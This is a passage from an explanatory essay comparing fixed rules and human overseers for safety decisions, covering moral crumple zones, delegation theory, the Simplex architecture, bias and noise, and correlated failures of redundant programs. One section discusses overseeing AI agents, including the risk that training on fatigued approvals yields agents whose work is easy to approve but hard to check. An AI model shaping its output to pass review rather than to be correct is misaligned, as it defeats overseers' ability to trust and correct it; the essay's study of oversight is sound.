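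Green argues that such policies can also do harm. A government may adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will check its results, and feel safe even though the check does little. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the result. He is writing about people who review individual predictions, such as a judge given a defendant's risk score. An operator who reads a level gauge has a clearer task and often finds out quickly whether the decision was right, so Green's finding may weaken the case for human oversight less there.

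The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this transfer of blame a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even though they had little control over it, and this protects the system and its makers.

Something similar happened to Petrov even though his call was correct. Forden and colleagues report that he believed investigators tried to make him a scapegoat to avoid admitting that the authorities had rushed flawed hardware into service. He received a reprimand for errors in his logbook. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, the minister of defence also had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer, so the blame did not fall only on Petrov.

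Green proposes that a government agency justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision, with evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification. Green does not want governments to abandon human oversight and leave decisions to algorithms.

Under this proposal, the people who chose the algorithm would have to answer for it. A fixed rule allows this kind of accountability. Somebody decided to set a tank's alarm at 99% of its height, and an inspector can ask that person why. But such accountability does less for a citizen who wants someone to look at an unusual case, which still requires a person with the time and authority to change the decision.

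### Keeping the ability to take over

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about the state of the process. When the system fails, they have to take over in difficult conditions with skills that have weakened from lack of use. The operators who came to rely on an automatic trip to end every tank transfer were in this position when the trip broke.

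This is an argument against handing a process entirely to a rule, because there may be nobody left who could run it or recognise that it was going wrong. But a person who only watches gets little practice either. Mitchell and colleagues wrote in an August 2026 position paper, "Oversight degrades the overseer." Bainbridge's irony is therefore a stronger argument for relying on people who regularly do the work than for relying on people who supervise a machine doing it.

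Mitchell and colleagues think the problem is worse with AI agents. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can review them, and the person is usually also trying to get a job done with its help. In one study the paper cites, experienced programmers coped by taking shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some of the other evidence is less directly related to oversight, such as early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

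The paper also describes how overseer fatigue could make AI agents harder to oversee. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. A tired overseer approves whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, so training on those approvals could produce agents whose work is easier to approve and harder to check. The paper presents this as a risk and reports no measurements of it.

Its proposals are for both the developers who build agents and the organisations that use them:

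- Before seeing an agent's recommendation, overseers would record their own view, so that the recommendation does not anchor their judgement. At high-stakes moments, the software would ask what evidence would change their mind.
- Agents would need permission only for decisions that require human judgement. They would present related actions together for review, after automated checks had dealt with whatever a machine can verify. This is partly a response to approval fatigue, which "People and automated checks as monitors of AI agents" covers.
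- Organisations would watch for signs of fading attention, such as shorter reviews with the same approval rate, or fewer requests for information when the stakes rise.
- Overseers would regularly do the underlying work without AI. They would also take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs in shifts.
- The overseer would know the subject and would not benefit from approving the output. Managers would drop output targets that discourage careful checking.

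Many of these ideas come from research on older kinds of automation, and a few are new. The paper argues for using several together but does not test the combination on people overseeing agents. Some of the ideas would be unpopular, since early evidence suggests users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking an overseer's attention is workplace surveillance, which an employer could also use to judge performance. Overseers who know managers are timing their reviews may learn to wait before clicking.

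Critics could reply that better explanations and logs would be enough. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that users seldom read explanations closely and that an explanation can be wrong or make people trust the system too much. They answer the objection that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary by arguing that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would take, and that safety rules require oversight now.

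Managers may be able to put an upper limit on a human overseer's risk, not just on a rule's. They could plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the overseer catches, much as engineers test a valve. If an overseer caught 59 planted errors in a row, a true miss rate above 5% would be unlikely, because an overseer with a rate that high would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all. An overseer who missed a planted error could be given a break or retraining before a real one got through. The count would be a fair guide only if overseers could not tell planted errors from real ones and did not become more alert because errors were now common. It would also cover only the kinds of error managers thought to plant.

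## The case for dividing authority between a rule and a person

A manager who plants errors in this way learns which mistakes an overseer catches, and could then leave those cases to the overseer and give the rest to a rule. Supporters of divided authority want to split the work from the start, with a person deciding cases where local knowledge matters and a rule taking over where a mistake would do too much harm. Economists and control engineers both have theories about how to divide the cases.

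### Freedom up to a limit

In what economists call the delegation problem, a principal, such as a company's headquarters, hands a decision to an agent, such as a division manager, who knows more about the case but wants something a little different. If headquarters can't correct this with bonuses or fines, it can only choose which actions to allow. Bengt Holmström first analysed the problem formally in 1977. A main finding since then, according to *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016), is that an agent who prefers higher actions than the principal does should usually be free to choose anything up to a threshold.

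Suppose, for example, that the best level at which to stop filling a tank changes from night to night and is equally likely to be anywhere from 80% to 90% full. Only the operator can tell what it is on a given night, but the operator is under pressure to accept whole deliveries and would always stop two percentage points too high. Let the harm be the square of the error, so that an error of two points does four times as much harm as an error of one.

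| Arrangement | Average harm per night |
|---|---|
| A rule always stops the flow at 85% | 8.3 |
| The operator chooses freely | 4.0 |
| The operator chooses freely up to 88% | 2.9 |

The rigid rule makes no use of what the operator knows, and free choice leaves the full two-point error every night. With a limit at 88%, the operator still chooses freely on 60% of nights. On the other nights, the flow is held at 88%, which is at most two points from the best level and usually closer.

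The limit is sometimes wrong. On a night when 90% would be best, both the operator and the depot's owner would prefer to exceed it. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) explains that the owner should still keep such a limit because an agent allowed to exceed it would do so too often. In the example, raising the limit to 90% would increase the average harm to 3.5.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied people who want to save but know they will be tempted to spend. A person's needs may change, so fixing all future spending in advance would be a mistake. They found that the best plan always includes a minimum level of saving. Some wishes to spend are larger than any real need could justify, so blocking them does no harm. In the tank example, an operator who wants to fill to 91% must be wrong, because the best level is never above 90%.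 The best limit is stricter still, blocking some justified choices in order to stop more unjustified ones.

The more tempted the operator is, the tighter the limit should be. If the operator tended to aim five points too high, the best limit would be 85%, which would apply every night and leave the operator no freedom.

Amador and colleagues showed that a simple limit is the best plan only if moderately large needs are not too much rarer than small ones. Otherwise, a plan may do better by also forbidding some choices in the middle of the range. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov (2013) corrected two of Amador and colleagues' results and showed that the best plan can include a pure waste of resources, even for people with the greatest need, because the waste makes a choice unattractive to those who don't need it.

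These models assume that the overseer knows the right action but errs in a known direction, as an operator under pressure to finish a delivery might. They are a worse fit for a tired operator who stops too early one night and too late the next. A limit would still catch that operator's most dangerous errors, but the formula for placing it would be different.

### An override that costs something

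A hard limit does the most harm in the rare cases when the right action is outside it. Many organisations therefore add an escape clause. Halac and Yared give the example of sales staff who can offer discounts up to a set percentage but need a supervisor's approval for larger ones. Germany's fiscal rule of 2010 allowed the government to exceed its deficit limit after a natural disaster or another emergency outside its control, provided that parliament approved and there was a plan to make up the difference.

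The paper proves that a threshold with an escape clause is the best arrangement if the burden of checking the agent's information is small enough. Suppose the tank operator can call an engineer, who checks the conditions and orders exactly the right level. The operator, who wants two points more than that, gains from calling only when the right level is above 88%, because on any other night the engineer would order a lower level than the operator could have without calling. On the nights when the operator would call, the limit does an average harm of 1.3 on the scale used above, so the calls are worth making if the burden of each is less than that.

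An override can also work without anyone checking the facts, if using it carries a penalty. The political economist Susanne Lohmann showed this for central banks in 1992. Governments are tempted to create surprise inflation because it briefly raises output. The public learns to expect this, so prices rise faster and output gains nothing. A law requiring zero inflation would remove the temptation, but the bank could then do nothing about an economic shock. In Lohmann's scheme, the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and can override the banker if it accepts a penalty. Accepting the penalty is worthwhile only after a large shock, so the banker responds to large shocks to avoid being overruled.

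Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, report that a strict central banker subject to a costly override does better than an independent banker who shares the public's preferences, and better than an independent banker who is simply stricter than the public. A banker who shares the public's preferences amounts to full discretion, while the strictest possible banker, who cares only about inflation, would act like a rigid rule. A rule with a costly override can therefore beat both full discretion and a rigid rule, provided the government sets the banker's strictness and the cost of an override correctly.

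A human overseer might have to give a written reason and get a second signature before overriding the rule. The overseer in the earlier example of rare exceptions made 90 correct overrides and 999 mistaken ones in 100,000 cases. Suppose the paperwork deterred a third of the correct overrides and nine-tenths of the mistaken ones, leaving 60 correct and about 100 mistaken. Allowing overrides would then be worthwhile if missing a real exception were more than 1.7 times as bad as a mistaken override, instead of eleven times. But this works only if people feel less sure when they are wrong. If they are just as confident about imagined exceptions as about real ones, the paperwork deters the same share of each and the ratio stays at eleven.

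Mihov and Sibert doubt that a government could choose the banker's preferences and the cost of an override as precisely as Lohmann's result requires. The public must also believe that the government would intervene in a crisis but not at other times. Britain's Treasury can instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances", but people are unlikely to agree on what those are, so a government could use the power in an ordinary downturn.

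Their alternative has two policy makers share the decision, with no override. Some policy makers always vote for zero inflation, as a rule would, and others weigh each shock. If the two disagree, they compromise. New flexible members often vote for zero inflation after small shocks to build a reputation for toughness, but they are more likely to respond to large ones. Over a wide range of conditions in the model, such a committee does better than either a zero-inflation rule or full discretion.

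### The Simplex architecture

Engineers use a similar division of authority to run software they can't fully check. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, described a way to install new control software while a system is running, and demonstrated it on equipment for making semiconductors. As Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, the design has three parts:

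- a high-performance controller, which normally runs the system but comes with no guarantee of safety;
- a safe controller, which is simpler and may do little more than bring the system to a halt;
- a safety monitor, which decides which of the two is in charge.

The monitor needs to check only whether the safe controller could still recover the system after it carried out the complex controller's command, not whether the command is a good one. If recovery would be possible, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise, it rejects it. The safe controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can recover the system.

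Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* applies the idea to people as well as software. After major surgery, a patient may control a pump that delivers morphine. The pump must be safe even if the patient presses the button too often, because nobody can verify the patient's judgement. Sha also describes the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within limits that a simpler second controller can handle. The second controller is based on one that had been used in the Boeing 747 for over 25 years.

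For the guarantee to hold, Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part, that the simple part acts in time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers assumed possible. The switch at Buncefield, which was missing its padlock, would have failed the last requirement.

Nesti and colleagues tested the design with neural networks controlling a balancing pendulum and a small rover. The backup prevented failures caused by the network in both tests. The researchers could calculate the pendulum's safe region from its equations of motion. For the rover, they could not easily write equations covering every unsafe situation, so they used limits of the kind a person would choose, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles.

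The fuel-depot tank works on the same principle if an operator runs the delivery and a trip closes the valve at 19.92 metres. Below that height the valve can still stop the flow in time, so the operator can be allowed to make mistakes. Auto GCAS works similarly with a pilot. The engineers' limit is the last point at which recovery is possible, unlike the economists' limit, which is a compromise between two kinds of error.

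### Which decisions should go to the rule

Four questions help to decide where a rule should take over:

- How fast does the hazard develop? If it develops faster than a person can notice and respond, only an automatic rule can stop it.
- Can the action be undone? If stopping is easy to reverse and the accident is not, a rule can be allowed to stop the process on weak evidence.
- How often does the case arise? Frequent cases provide the data to write and test a rule. They also give people practice, so a rare case is hard for both.
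- Can anyone write the danger down? A rule needs a measurable limit.

The last question matters most for software whose changes have no physical limit to measure. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes checking changes to cloud computing systems before AI agents make them. The checking software can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but its judgement of whether a change is a mistake remains probabilistic.

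The answers for the tank change as it fills. At the filling rate in the British guidance, the level rises 4 centimetres a minute. When the tank is 90% full, the operator has 50 minutes before it overflows, which is enough time to check a doubtful gauge or call the supplier. By the time the trip acts, it is too late for a person to respond. Fillings are frequent, a single number describes the danger, and a needless stop does far less harm than an overflow. The operator should therefore run the delivery and be free to stop it early, but should not be able to keep it going past the trip.

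A social worker who receives a report of child neglect faces a very different decision. The danger usually develops over days or weeks, though sometimes within hours. Leaving a child in a dangerous home and removing a child needlessly can both do lasting harm. An agency sees many reports, but the facts that matter differ between families, and nobody can fully define what counts as a parent coping. A person should therefore make most of the decision, though rules can still help where the danger is easier to define. An agency might require a same-day visit if a baby has an unexplained fracture, and a second person's agreement before anyone removes a child.

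### Objections

The person who draws the boundary can be as biased as the operator it is meant to restrain. The manager who set a tank's alarm at 99% drew a useless one. A boundary can also be too cautious. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a Simplex system can give its complex controller only as much freedom as engineers can prove safe. If the proof is cautious, the backup takes over when nothing is wrong. They propose recalculating the safe region as conditions change and choosing among several backup controllers. In the tank, halving the filling rate would allow the trip to be set 4 centimetres higher. But a moving boundary is harder for an operator to predict and for an inspector to check.

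Bainbridge's objection, that people lose skills they seldom use, applies strongly where a rule handles routine cases and a person handles exceptions. If one case in a thousand needs a person and ten cases arise each day, the person acts about once every 100 days. The objection is weaker where the person does the daily work and the rule acts only at the limit, as with the tank. Even then, operators may start to treat the limit as the normal way to stop, like the crew who let a trip end every transfer. A site can watch for this by counting trips and investigating each one.

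Divided authority can blur responsibility too. The operator may assume that the trip will act, while the engineer who designed it may assume that the operator is watching. A site can reduce the confusion by naming one person responsible for the limit and another for decisions within it, and by recording who used an override and why. These steps don't fully solve the problem of the moral crumple zone, because managers can still blame an operator for not using an override, even if the paperwork was meant to discourage overrides.

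Both theories also assume that the person adds something the rule lacks. Experiments are needed to test whether people given this power improve on the rule, as discussed in "Whether people who can overrule a rule improve on it".

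## When variation in an overseer raises risk

Variation in an overseer can raise risk, lower it or make no difference, depending on how much harm each mistake does and whether mistakes tend to happen together. The case for fixed rules starts from the premise that people vary, but that alone doesn't show that human oversight is more dangerous.

The simplest case is a single hazard that does the same harm whoever misses it. Risk is the severity of an outcome multiplied by its likelihood, as Rushby explains in *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009). Let *L* be the loss if the overseer misses the hazard, and let *m* be the overseer's miss rate, meaning the probability of missing it. If a site picks the overseer at random from its staff, then

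risk = (average of *m* across the staff) × *L*.

A crew in which everyone misses 10% of hazards is as risky as one in which half the members miss 2% and half miss 18%. A rule that misses 10% is no safer than either crew. For this kind of hazard, risk depends on the average miss rate, not on the spread between people, so variation alone is not an argument against human overseers.

The formula assumes that a hazard is as likely to reach a good overseer as a bad one. If the weaker half of the second crew works nights, and three-quarters of the hazards arise at night, the crew misses 0.75 × 18% + 0.25 × 2%, or 14%, of them. But a manager who finds out which overseers are weak has an easy way to improve the crew, since bringing the weaker half up to the standard of the rest would cut the average miss rate from 10% to 2%.

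### Bias and noise in graded judgements

Many errors of judgement are a matter of degree, such as setting a dose slightly too high. A common measure of accuracy for such judgements is the mean squared error, the average of the squared errors.

Let *e* be the error of one judgement and *b* the average of all the errors, which is the bias. Let *d* be the difference between *e* and *b*. Then *e*² = *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². Over many judgements the middle term averages out to zero, because the differences above and below the average cancel. The average of *d*² is the square of the standard deviation, *s*, which measures the noise. Therefore

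mean squared error = *b*² + *s*², or bias² + noise².

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent most of his career studying bias. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, he calls this equation "completely trivial" but extremely important, because it makes noise as serious as bias of the same size. He became interested after seeing how much insurance underwriters disagreed about identical cases. ("How much human overseers vary" covers such noise audits.)

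Suppose a rule has a bias of 3 and no noise, and a person has a bias of 1 and noise of 4. The rule's mean squared error is 9 and the person's is 1 + 16, or 17, so the rule is more accurate despite its larger bias. But averaging the judgements of four such people halves the noise to 2, if their errors are independent apart from the shared bias. The average's mean squared error is 1 + 4, or 5, which is lower than the rule's.

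The group loses this advantage if its members tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two members' departures from the average error is *r*, the group's mean squared error is 5 + 12*r*, which exceeds the rule's once *r* is above one-third. The correlation could easily be higher than that among people who trained together or discussed the case beforehand. Averaging also takes time, which an operator may not have while a tank is filling. And an engineer who discovers that a rule is always three points too high can correct it by subtracting three, but no fixed correction can remove random variation in people's judgments.

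A rule can have neither bias nor noise and still be inaccurate. In the earlier example, the tank's best stopping level varied between 80% and 90%, so a rule that always stopped at 85% was consistent and right on average. Its mean squared error was 8.3 because it could not respond to conditions that changed from night to night. When cases differ, the equation needs a third term for how much the overseer's average error varies from case to case. A rule has no noise, but this term can be large if the rule ignores something important.

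Squared error also penalizes stopping too early as much as stopping too late, which is wrong for many hazards. Suppose levels up to 95% are safe and higher ones are dangerous. The four operators who would stop an identical filling at 84, 88, 92 and 96% average 90%, which is safe, but noise puts one of them over the limit. A switch set to 94% never exceeds the limit, even if the ideal level is 90%, while one set to 99% always does. Noise is harmful here because the operators' average is below the limit. If a crew's average were above it, noise would help, since some operators would stop in time by luck.

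If a crew's stopping levels vary, the site can reduce the risk by telling the crew to aim lower. The standard deviation of those four stopping levels is about 4.5 points. If the levels follow a bell curve, the crew must aim for 81%, about 14 points below the limit, to exceed it less than one time in a thousand. The site then uses less of its storage space, but the variation adds little risk.

### Scattered misses and clustered misses

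Most overseers face many hazards, and the same number of misses can do much more or less harm depending on how the misses are distributed. Suppose ten hazards arise and the average miss rate is 10%, so the expected number of misses is one. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives the standard formula for the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent trials, each with probability *p* of failure: 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

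If every person misses 10% of hazards, the chance of at least one miss in ten hazards is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Suppose instead that half the staff miss 2% and half miss 18%, and one person, picked at random, handles all ten hazards. The chance of at least one miss is then 18% with a good overseer and 86% with a poor one, or 52% overall. Finally, suppose a rule always catches nine types of hazard and always misses a tenth, equally common type. If all ten hazards are of the same type, the rule has a 90% chance of catching them all and a 10% chance of catching none.

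| Overseer | Expected misses | At least one miss | Three or more misses | All ten missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every person misses 10% | 1 | 65% | 7% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Half miss 2%, half miss 18%, and one person handles all ten | 1 | 52% | 13% | about 1 in 56 million |
| A rule is blind to one type in ten, and all ten share a type | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Which overseer is safest depends on how the loss grows with the number of misses:

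- If each miss does the same harm, as when each one spoils a batch of product, all three are equally good.
- If the first miss does nearly all the harm, the rule is best. One leak of a secret is as bad as ten, and the rule is the least likely to let any through.
- If several misses together do far more harm than the same number spread over years, people are best. A fire service that can handle one burning tank may be helpless against ten. If the loss is the square of the number of misses, the average loss is 1.9 for the uniform staff, 2.5 for the varied staff and 10 for the rule.

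When one person handles every hazard, variation between people therefore makes a perfect record more likely, because that person may be one of the good ones, but it also nearly doubles the chance of three or more misses. A site can remove this added risk by giving each hazard to a different, randomly chosen person, but the chance of at least one miss then rises to 65%, the same as for the uniform staff.

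The rule's results depend heavily on the assumption that the hazards share a type. If there were one hazard of each type, the rule would always miss exactly one. But if someone trying to get past the rule learned which type it misses, they could make every hazard that type, and the rule would then miss all ten.

If the hazards arrive one at a time and misses are easy to see, engineers can correct the rule after a miss, before the next hazard arrives. In the example, this leaves a 10% chance of a single miss, so the expected number of misses falls from one to 0.1. Engineers can't correct the rule in time if all ten hazards arrive at once at different sites, or if nobody notices the misses. False alarms can cluster in the same way, as when Michigan's automated fraud system wrongly accused large numbers of benefit claimants (see "How fixed rules fail").

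### When two safeguards miss the same case

Adding a second safeguard should make a process much safer, provided that it catches what the first one misses. Let *a* and *b* now be the miss rates of two safeguards, and suppose that an accident happens only if both miss. Then

joint miss rate = *a* × *b* + *c*,

where *c* is the covariance. It is zero if the two safeguards miss cases independently, positive if they tend to miss the same cases, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

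Suppose an operator misses 10% of dangerous fillings and an automatic switch misses 1%. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 in 1,000 dangerous fillings. If instead they read the same gauge, and faults in that gauge cause half of the switch's misses, the operator misses those fillings too, and the joint miss rate rises to about 5.5 in 1,000. This is called common-cause failure. Each safeguard is as reliable as before, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

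The effect can be very large when failure rates are small. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that run once a second and vote on each output. Each program fails once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together in a given hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

Safeguards can also fail together when they have no parts in common, because some cases are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the consequences for programs written by separate programmers. Let *t* be the difficulty of a case, meaning the proportion of all possible programs that would fail on it. Two programs chosen independently both fail on that case with probability *t*². Averaged over all cases,

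joint failure rate = (average of *t*)² + variance of *t*.

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between cases, and it replaces the covariance in the earlier formula. It is zero only if every case is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if the coins were independent.

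The same reasoning applies to human overseers. Suppose 90% of dangerous cases are easy and a typical person misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and a typical person misses 91%. The average miss rate is 10%, so if two people's misses were independent, both would miss 1% of cases. Because they tend to miss the same hard cases, both would miss 8.3%, and the second person would add very little protection.

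Taking a majority vote among several overseers can raise the error rate. If 60% of people get a certain kind of case wrong, a majority of three will be wrong 65% of the time. Voting does help in one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, where using five programs cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, but the improvement would be more than 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently.

#### Knight and Leveson's experiment

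*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program was a fixed rule for deciding whether radar signals came from a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. Once a program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

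Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on only about 126 cases. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so it could not plausibly be chance.

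Many of the shared mistakes involved subtle points of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer's arithmetic had limited precision. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the shared mistakes.

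Knight and Leveson wrote that their result covered only one problem and did not mean that using several programs was useless. Some supporters of the technique disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), testing 48 programs that various coding agents wrote from the original specification. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs calculated the circle through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

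Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and voting is good at removing an outlier like that. Voting could not help when two of the three programs shared a mistake, and the worst trios still failed on 419 cases.

A larger study supports the idea that programs fail together most often on hard cases. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 mostly small or older AI models write programs for 224 problems. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, compared with 72% on tests of extreme or unusual inputs. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement possible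 if their failures had been independent, and only 24% when all five came from the same model.

#### Choosing safeguards that fail differently

A second safeguard helps a site most when it tends to miss different cases from the first. Suppose half of the dangerous cases are subtle and half are fast. Two people who each miss 18% of the fast cases and 2% of the subtle ones have an average miss rate of 10%, and 1.6% of all cases get past both of them. If a rule that misses 2% of the fast cases and 18% of the subtle ones replaces one person, the rule's average miss rate is also 10%, but the joint miss rate falls to 0.36%, well below the 1% expected if misses were independent.

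Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, shows that deliberately different safeguards can in theory fail together less often than independent ones. This is the strongest mathematical argument for combining a rule with a person, but it depends on the rule and the person tending to fail on different cases. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this kind of analysis to people reading X-rays for cancer with a computer's help. "People and automated checks as monitors of AI agents" gives a joint catch rate for people and a classifier.

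Engineers can also reduce their reliance on safeguards failing independently by making one safeguard very simple. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a main protection system with about 100,000 lines of software and a much simpler hard-wired backup. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, suggests estimating the probability that such a backup has any design flaw. Suppose the main system fails one time in 10,000 and the backup has a 1% chance of being flawed. Even if a flawed backup failed whenever the main system did, the probability of both failing would be only one in a million.

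This calculation still assumes that the main system's failures are unrelated to whether the backup is flawed, but Littlewood considers this assumption much more plausible than the assumption that two complex systems fail independently. The calculation also covers only design flaws, whereas the switch at Buncefield, which was simple, failed because nobody had fitted a padlock.

### What a clean test record shows

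Supporters of rules value being able to test a rule before relying on it. A rule with a true miss rate *p* will pass *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the miss rate is one in 1,000, the chance of passing 3,000 tests is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%, and the chance is even lower if the miss rate is higher. After 3,000 tests without a miss, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in 1,000.

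If *n* tests produce no failures, they support an upper limit of about 3 ÷ *n* on the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported no serious complications from keyhole operations. Some of the reports covered so few patients that the true rate of blood-vessel injuries leading to death or the loss of a limb could have been 12 in 100, even though none were recorded.

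Stronger claims need many more tests. According to Littlewood, 99% confidence in the same limit of one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 tests without a failure, and a limit of one in 10,000 requires ten times as many. Testing is impractical for the reliability that aircraft need. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, ten copies would have to run for about 114,000 years before engineers could expect to see a failure.

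Correcting a program makes its earlier tests less useful, because the correction may introduce a new fault. Littlewood says the conservative approach is to treat the corrected program as new and count only the tests it has passed since the correction. This weakens the claimed advantage that engineers can repair a rule at every site at once, because they cannot simply carry over the earlier evidence that the rule was safe.

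The tests must also resemble the cases the rule will be used on. Rushby says a valid test programme picks each kind of case with exactly the probability it has in real operation. If testers left out a kind that makes up 1% of future cases, and the rule misses all of them, it could pass 3,000 tests and still miss at least 1% of cases, ten times the claimed limit. Running the same test 3,000 times adds no evidence after the first run, because a fixed rule that passes once will pass every time.

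The tests that supported the original approval of Sizewell B's software were intensive but not representative in this sense. Experts had to combine them with other evidence, such as analysis of the code, and agreed that the combined evidence justified a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, short of the original requirement of one in 10,000. Designers cannot draw representative tests for a danger nobody has foreseen, so a clean record provides the least evidence about the cases where supporters of human oversight think people are most needed.

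The same arithmetic applies to people, as in the earlier example of planted errors, although a person may change from year to year. Testing a person 3,000 times is also expensive. A more modest claim needs far fewer tests. For example, 29 tests without a miss are enough for 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%.

Comparing upper limits can mislead when one overseer has been tested much more than another. A rule with 3,000 clean tests has an upper limit of 0.1%, and a person with 59 has an upper limit of about 5%, but the person may be just as good. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparisons based on the rule of three can be incoherent, and that combining several upper limits gives a more pessimistic result than intended.

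### Adding the cost of false alarms

An overseer that stopped every process would never miss a hazard, so a fair comparison must include false alarms. Let *h* be the proportion of cases that are dangerous, *f* the proportion of harmless cases that the overseer stops, and *C* the cost of each false alarm. With *m* and *L* as before,

average cost per case = *h* × *m* × *L* + (1 − *h*) × *f* × *C*.

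Suppose one case in 1,000 is dangerous. A strict rule misses 1% of dangerous cases and stops 5% of harmless ones, while a person misses 10% and stops 1%. The site could use either alone, let either one stop the process, or require both to agree before stopping it. The table gives the expected results for 100,000 cases if the rule and the person err independently. Losses are in units of one false alarm.

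| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 200 | If a miss costs 1,000 | If a miss costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 1 | 4,995 | 5,195 | 5,995 | 14,995 |
| Person alone | 10 | 999 | 2,999 | 10,999 | 100,999 |
| Either can stop | 0.1 | 5,944 | 5,964 | 6,044 | 6,944 |
| Both must agree to stop | 10.9 | 50 | 2,230 | 10,950 | 109,050 |

The best arrangement depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, the site should require the rule and the person to agree before stopping the process. At 1,000, the rule alone is slightly better than letting either one stop the process, because adding the person prevents 0.9 misses but causes 949 more false alarms. At 10,000, letting either one stop it is clearly better than the rule alone. But if the person tends to miss the same cases as the rule, this arrangement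 prevents fewer misses and still produces most of the extra false alarms.

Variation among overseers also has a drawback that can be seen only by counting false alarms as well as misses. Suppose everyone on a crew is equally good at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones, but some need more evidence than others before they stop the process. In the standard model from signal detection theory, the evidence in each group of cases follows a bell curve. Assume the average for dangerous cases is three standard deviations above that for harmless ones.

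If everyone on the crew uses the threshold that misses 10% of dangerous cases, the crew stops about 4% of harmless ones. If half the crew is strict enough to miss only 2% and the other half lenient enough to miss 18%, the average miss rate is still 10%, but the crew stops nearly 10% of harmless cases, because the strict half adds far more false alarms than the lenient half avoids. The site could prevent these extra false alarms by getting its staff to agree on how much evidence justifies a stop, without replacing any of them with a rule.

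## How much human overseers vary

An organisation can find out how much its overseers disagree by giving them all the same cases. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, calls this a noise audit and describes one at an insurance company. Managers wrote realistic cases, and underwriters, who set the price of a policy, priced them independently without knowing that the exercise was about disagreement. The researchers then calculated the difference between two underwriters' prices for the same case as a percentage of the average of the two. The company's executives expected a typical difference of about 10%, but the median was 55%, which is the difference between a price of $9,500 and one of $16,700. Among claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, the median difference was 43%.

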